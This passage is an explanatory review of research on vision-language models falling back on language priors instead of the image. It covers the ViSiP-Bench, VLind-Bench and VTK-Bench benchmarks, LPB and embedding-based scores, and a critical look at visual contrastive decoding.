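PAR = (questions with *a*<sub>V</sub> = *a*<sub>B</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> ≠ *a*\*) / (questions with *a*<sub>B</sub> ≠ *a*\*)

Here are six invented results for one model.

| Question | Without the image | Right answer | With the image | Outcome |
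|---|---|---|---|---|
| What color are the bananas? | yellow | green | yellow | prior survives |
| What color is the swan? | white | black | black | image wins |
| How many propellers does the drone have? | 4 | 8 | 4 | prior survives |
| What shape is the watermelon? | round | square | square | image wins |
| What number did the boy write? | 114 | 110 | 112 | other mistake |
| What color is the dolphin? | pink | pink | pink | dropped |

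Five questions remain after the dolphin question is removed. The model falls back on its prior in two of them, so PAR is 2/5, or 40%. Accuracy on the same five questions, which Ma, Zhuang and colleagues call filtered accuracy, is also 40%. The question about the boy's number lowers accuracy but doesn't count toward PAR, because the model misread the number without falling back on its prior. Ordinary accuracy would include the dolphin question as a success, giving 3/6, or 50%.

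Without an image, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small 2025 model, answers that dolphins are pink. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues found that models give the same no-image answer less than 80% of the time, so a fixed list of "common-sense" answers will not match some models' priors. In earlier benchmarks of this kind, models could answer more than 15% of the items correctly with no image.

ViSiP-Bench has 4,500 image-question pairs. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 language model, listed 1,200 common expectations and wrote three rare but possible exceptions to each. The images are web photographs where enough existed and generated pictures otherwise. The table shows eight of the 24 models tested.

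| Model | PAR | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 26.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview (2025) | 28.6 | 68.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (2025) | 30.0 | 63.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 30.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 42.7 | 51.3 |
| InternVL3.5-2B (2025) | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B (2024) | 72.1 | 21.5 |

The paper's results mostly contradict its claim that reliance on priors "does not improve with scale". PAR falls as the models grow in all six open model families, except for a 0.15-point difference between the two largest InternVL3 models. In the InternVL3.5 family, it drops from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion.

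GPT-5.5 answered from its prior on 12% of the questions about physical properties and 35% of those about science and mathematics, such as reading an incorrect sum written by a child. Every other model also did worst on science and mathematics.

For open models, whose probabilities are available, the paper adds a finer measure, Visual Information Gain, which is the change in the log-odds of the right answer when the image is added. If the probability rises from 5% to 60%, the gain is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.05/0.95), or 3.35. The gain is positive whenever the image makes the right answer more likely, even if the model's choice stays the same. Larger models had a greater share of high gains, but their share of very low gains did not fall by a similar amount.

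### Ruling out other reasons for a wrong answer

A model may answer "yellow" for green bananas because it relies on its prior or because it can't make out the bananas. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses four tests in sequence to distinguish these causes.

- Commonsense knowledge: with an ordinary picture, does the model know that the statue holds a torch?
- Visual perception: with the sword picture, does it recognize the statue?
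- Commonsense bias: if a text also states that the statue holds a sword, will the model accept this?
- Language prior: with the picture alone, will it say that the statue holds a sword?

VLind-Bench has 302 scenarios and 2,576 images. Each test pairs a true statement with a false one, and the model must judge both correctly, so a model that always answers "true" scores zero. Only instances that pass the earlier tests count toward the score on the last test.

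LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B, both from 2023, had almost the same raw accuracy on the last test (20.9% and 21.0%), but when the filter kept only the instances they were equipped to answer, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. GPT-4o (2024) scored 89.8%, GPT-4V (2023) 77.6% and the much smaller OmniLMM-12B (2024) 81.4%. Lee and colleagues attribute OmniLMM's result to its training on answers in which people had corrected only the parts that contradicted the image.

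The filter also leaves each model with a different set of questions. LLaVA-1.5-13B passed both commonsense tests on about a quarter of the instances and GPT-4o on 90%, so their final scores are not strictly comparable.

Text in the prompt is another possible cause. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, built ViLP, a set of 300 questions with 900 images in which a question can contain a distracting statement. A model that follows such a statement is relying on the prompt, which is a different fault from relying on its training. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VTK-Bench*, reworked ViLP in November 2026 to separate the two. In one item, the image shows a drone with eight propellers, the prompt describes it as having six, and a typical drone has four, so the model's answer shows whether it followed the image, the prompt or its training.

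| Model | Followed the image | Followed the prompt | Followed its prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (2025) | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

All 11 models followed the prior more often than the prompt, but a flaw in the design could produce this result by itself. Lu and colleagues swap the positions of the image's answer and the prompt's answer between two versions of each item, but the prior's answer is always option A. Option A is also the expected choice in both preliminary checks, so a model that always picked A would pass them and score 100% for following its prior. Language models are known to favor certain option letters, as Lu and colleagues note, so anyone who reuses VTK-Bench should shuffle all three options.

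### Changing the question instead of the image

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, from June 2026, keeps the image fixed and varies the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each of 540 images from 21 existing benchmarks. Three build on the original question. Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone, so its wording is not based on any published question that a model might have memorized.

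| Model | Original question | Question written from the image alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 74.3 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 69.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 64.8 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 mini (2025) | 61.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 58.9 | 27.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 50.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) | 49.8 | 10.0 |
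| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 47.2 | 13.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (2025) | 45.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision (2024) | 39.8 | 15.2 |

The paper takes the drop as evidence that models rely on the wording, but its no-image test undermines this. The six small open models tested without the image could rarely answer even the original questions, so guessing from the text cannot explain their much higher scores with the image. The new questions are harder, as the prompt used to generate them required, and human reviewers had to correct 43% of Gemini's answers for the hardest set. The summary that open models score 10–16% on that set also omits Qwen3.5-9B, which had the highest score of all.

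The no-image run is useful because it shows that the test's answers are hard to guess. Nobody ran it for the five other models, including all the closed ones.

The paper also reports training Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on questions from sources outside the benchmark rose from 40.9% to as much as 58.4%. However, accuracy with the image does not by itself show whether the model relies less on its priors.

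### Scoring a single answer

The benchmarks described so far need both labeled answers and images that contradict common sense. Two other methods compare a model's behavior with and without the image and need no labeled answers.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, published one in November 2026, a score called LPB (for language prior bias). It rests on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A player's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Here the players are the words of the question and patches of the image, and the value of a group *S* of players is

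*v*(*S*) = KL(*p*<sub>text</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>∅</sub>) − KL(*p*<sub>text</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>S</sub>)

*p*<sub>text</sub> is the model's probability distribution over answers given the text alone, *p*<sub>S</sub> is the distribution when it receives only the players in *S*, and *p*<sub>∅</sub> is the distribution when it receives none. KL measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The value is positive when the players in *S* move the model's distribution closer to *p*<sub>text</sub> and negative when they move it further away.

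In the green bananas example, the only two players are the whole question and the whole image. Given the question alone, both models below answer "yellow" with 90% probability. With no input, that probability is 50%.

| | Model that uses the image | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yellow" with image only | 30% | 50% |
| Probability of "yellow" with both | 20% | 85% |
| Value of the question alone | 0.37 | 0.37 |
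| Value of the image alone | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Value of both | −0.78 | 0.36 |
| Question's share φ<sub>T</sub> | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Image's share φ<sub>V</sub> | −0.79 | −0.01 |
| LPB | −0.46 | 0.36 |

The question's share is the average of its value alone and of what it adds to the image, and the image's share works the same way. LPB then combines them:

LPB = φ<sub>T</sub> − [ln(1 + e<sup>−φ<sub>V</sub></sup>) − ln 2]

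The full method uses the average share per word and per image patch. Computing it for one answer takes 1,500 runs of the model, or about 23 seconds, so Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network that estimates it in 0.13 seconds.

In pooled results from nine open models on VLind-Bench's language-prior questions, 96% of answers with LPB scores in the lowest tenth were correct, compared with 15% of those in the highest tenth. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the LPB score's ability to identify wrong answers was 0.835. It was only 0.640 for Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary yes/no questions from VQA v2.

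In VLind-Bench the text-only answer is usually wrong, so moving away from it is usually right. But a model that carefully examines a photograph of yellow bananas will give the same answer as its prior, and LPB gives it no credit for using the image. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn against using the score where the text alone properly settles the question, and against ranking different models by it.

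They also added LPB to the training loss. With this term, eight models trained on VQA v2 yes/no questions scored an average of 4.5 points higher on the VLind-Bench questions than with the same training without it, and seven of the eight improved. In a separate experiment, a search for prompt prefixes that lower LPB corrected 113 of the 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered wrongly, while a fixed prefix corrected 7. These are true/false questions and the search ran only on wrong answers, so every change of answer was a correction, and the experiment didn't measure how many right answers the same search would spoil.

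Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, ran each question with and without the image and measured how far apart the model's internal vectors were at each layer. In all ten open models they tested, the distance stayed similar for all questions in the early layers. From a certain layer on, it grew much faster for questions where the image changed the model's answer. This happens at layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at about 60% of the depth in three sizes of Gemma 3.

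The Total Visual Integration score is the average distance from that layer onward. On VLind-Bench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its rank correlation with right answers was 0.72, compared with 0.09 for the amount of the model's attention to the image and 0.30 for the difference between the final outputs. With InternVL3-8B on ViLP, the score had almost no advantage over the output difference, which is much simpler to compute (0.57 compared with 0.56).

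### Which models these results describe

| Work | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP (2023); LLaVA-NeXT, OmniLMM, MiniCPM-V 2 (2024) | GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision (2023); GPT-4o (2024) |
| Long and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP (2023); LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision, Llama 3.2 Vision (2024); Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3, Gemma 3, Eagle 2.5, SmolVLM (2025) | none |
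| Ma, Zhuang and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision (2024); Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3, InternVL3.5 (2025); Qwen3.5 (2026) | Gemini 3 Flash preview (2025); GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
| Lu and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision (2024); Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL (2025); Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 (2026) | none |
| Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues | Qwen2-VL, Tarsier (2024); Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 (2025); Molmo2 (2026) | none |

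Most of these are open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The newest closed ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are older than the strongest models of late 2026. PAR fell with size in every open family, so the strongest models may keep their priors less often than these do, but these results don't show that they have stopped. The no-image procedure needs only a model's answers, so a tester can run it on a new model through an ordinary interface. LPB, Visual Information Gain and the internal distances need the model's probabilities or internal vectors.

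### Subtracting the answer the model gives without the image

CF-VQA subtracts the score an answer gets from the question alone. The corresponding remedy for pretrained models is contrastive decoding, which, unlike Causal-LLaVA, leaves the model unchanged. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the version for images, known as VCD, to reduce hallucination, the naming of objects that are not in the picture.

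A language model writes one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives every candidate a score. VCD computes the scores ℓ twice at each step, once with the image *v* and once with a copy *v*′ blurred by random noise, and then uses

ℓ<sub>VCD</sub> = (1 + α) ℓ(*v*) − α ℓ(*v*′) = ℓ(*v*) + α [ℓ(*v*) − ℓ(*v*′)]

The term in square brackets is the same kind of difference as CF-VQA's total indirect effect. VCD adds α times this difference to the ordinary score instead of replacing the score with it. VCD also needs no question-only branch, because the model itself supplies the prior.

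Suppose the model gives "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" a score of 0 when it has no usable image, and that α = 1.

| Photograph | Yellow, green with the image | Yellow, green after VCD | Answer before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green bananas | 2.5, 2.0 | 2.0, 4.0 | yellow, then green |
| Too dark to see | 3.0, 0.0 | 3.0, 0.0 | yellow both times |
| Yellow bananas in greenish light | 2.4, 1.0 | 1.8, 2.0 | yellow, then green |

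VCD handles the dark photograph better than CF-VQA, which answered "green" for it. But VCD gets the last photograph wrong, which the ordinary model got right. With α = 1, VCD overturns the expected answer whenever the image cuts that answer's lead by more than half, whether or not the image really favors another answer.

Several successors to VCD subtract different scores. *CHASD* (2026) lists methods that use crops of the image, blank images or shuffled image pieces. *Mask What Matters* (2026) describes Instruction Contrastive Decoding, which keeps the image and subtracts the scores the model gives under a misleading instruction. According to *DAMRO* (2024), Favero and colleagues subtract the scores the model gives from text alone, which is closest to CF-VQA. Like CF-VQA's constant *c*, each of these is a choice about what counts as a "missing" image, and that choice affects the result.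 For example, noise leaves some of the picture visible, so VCD gives no extra weight to the parts that can still be seen.

The best recent evidence in favor comes from ViSiP-Bench, where Ma, Zhuang and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen3-VL-8B. PAI strengthens attention to the image and subtracts text-only scores. Three other methods retrain the model. Post-hoc penalizes answers that are likely with an empty image, NaPO trains on preferences between answers, and MAPS trains on sentences about rare but real cases. MMStar is a test of general visual ability.

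| Method | PAR | Filtered accuracy | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 51.3 | 70.9 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 47.7 | 43.1 | – |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.6 | 53.0 | – |
| VCD | 39.2 | 55.5 | – |
| PAI | 39.0 | 55.2 | – |
| NaPO | 37.1 | 57.3 | 66.5 |
| MAPS | 35.1 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| Post-hoc | 32.1 | 61.9 | 56.2 |

VCD and PAI gain about four points of accuracy, but this test favors them in the way that VQA-CP favors inversion. Its filter keeps only questions where the no-image answer is wrong, so pushing the model away from that answer always helps. A program that forbade the no-image answer would have a PAR of zero. If the model then picked at random among the other three options in the 42.7% of cases where it had kept its prior, its filtered accuracy would rise by 14 points to about 65%, above every method in the table. The same program would do very badly on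 ordinary questions, where the prior is often right. The dashes in the last column are therefore the most important gap, because without scores on ordinary questions we can't tell how much accuracy VCD and PAI lose there. The Post-hoc result shows that the loss can be large.

Object hallucination questions are a harder test because the expected object is sometimes present. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (July 2026) found that the shift the subtraction produces carries no information about whether the model is hallucinating at any layer, including those where the model's internal vectors already show whether the object is present.

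Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) can raise accuracy by shifting the threshold between "yes" and "no". Suppose that, with a blurred image, the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 1 on nearly every question of the form "Is there a chair?". With α = 1, VCD doubles the lead "yes" has with the original image and subtracts 1, so every "yes" with a lead below 0.5 becomes "no", whether or not the image contains a chair. If the model answered "yes" too often, this raises accuracy, but moving the threshold by hand would have done the same.

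In free-form descriptions, the July 2026 paper attributes the gain to a rule called the adaptive plausibility constraint. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) explains that VCD includes this rule to limit the penalty according to the model's confidence with the original image. In practice, the rule discards every word whose original probability is below a set fraction β of the top word's. If four words have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and β is 0.5, only the first remains. A model that had been sampling words by probability now always writes the most likely one, and this alone makes it invent less. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* also argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination.

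The negative results are consistent with the positive correlations of LPB and the internal distances. A large difference between the runs with and without the image usually means that the model answered correctly if the images were chosen to contradict the prior, but on ordinary images it only means that the image influenced the model. Tests of a subtraction method should compare it with the plausibility rule alone, with always choosing the most likely word, and with a fixed shift between "yes" and "no", and include ordinary images for which the expected answer is correct.
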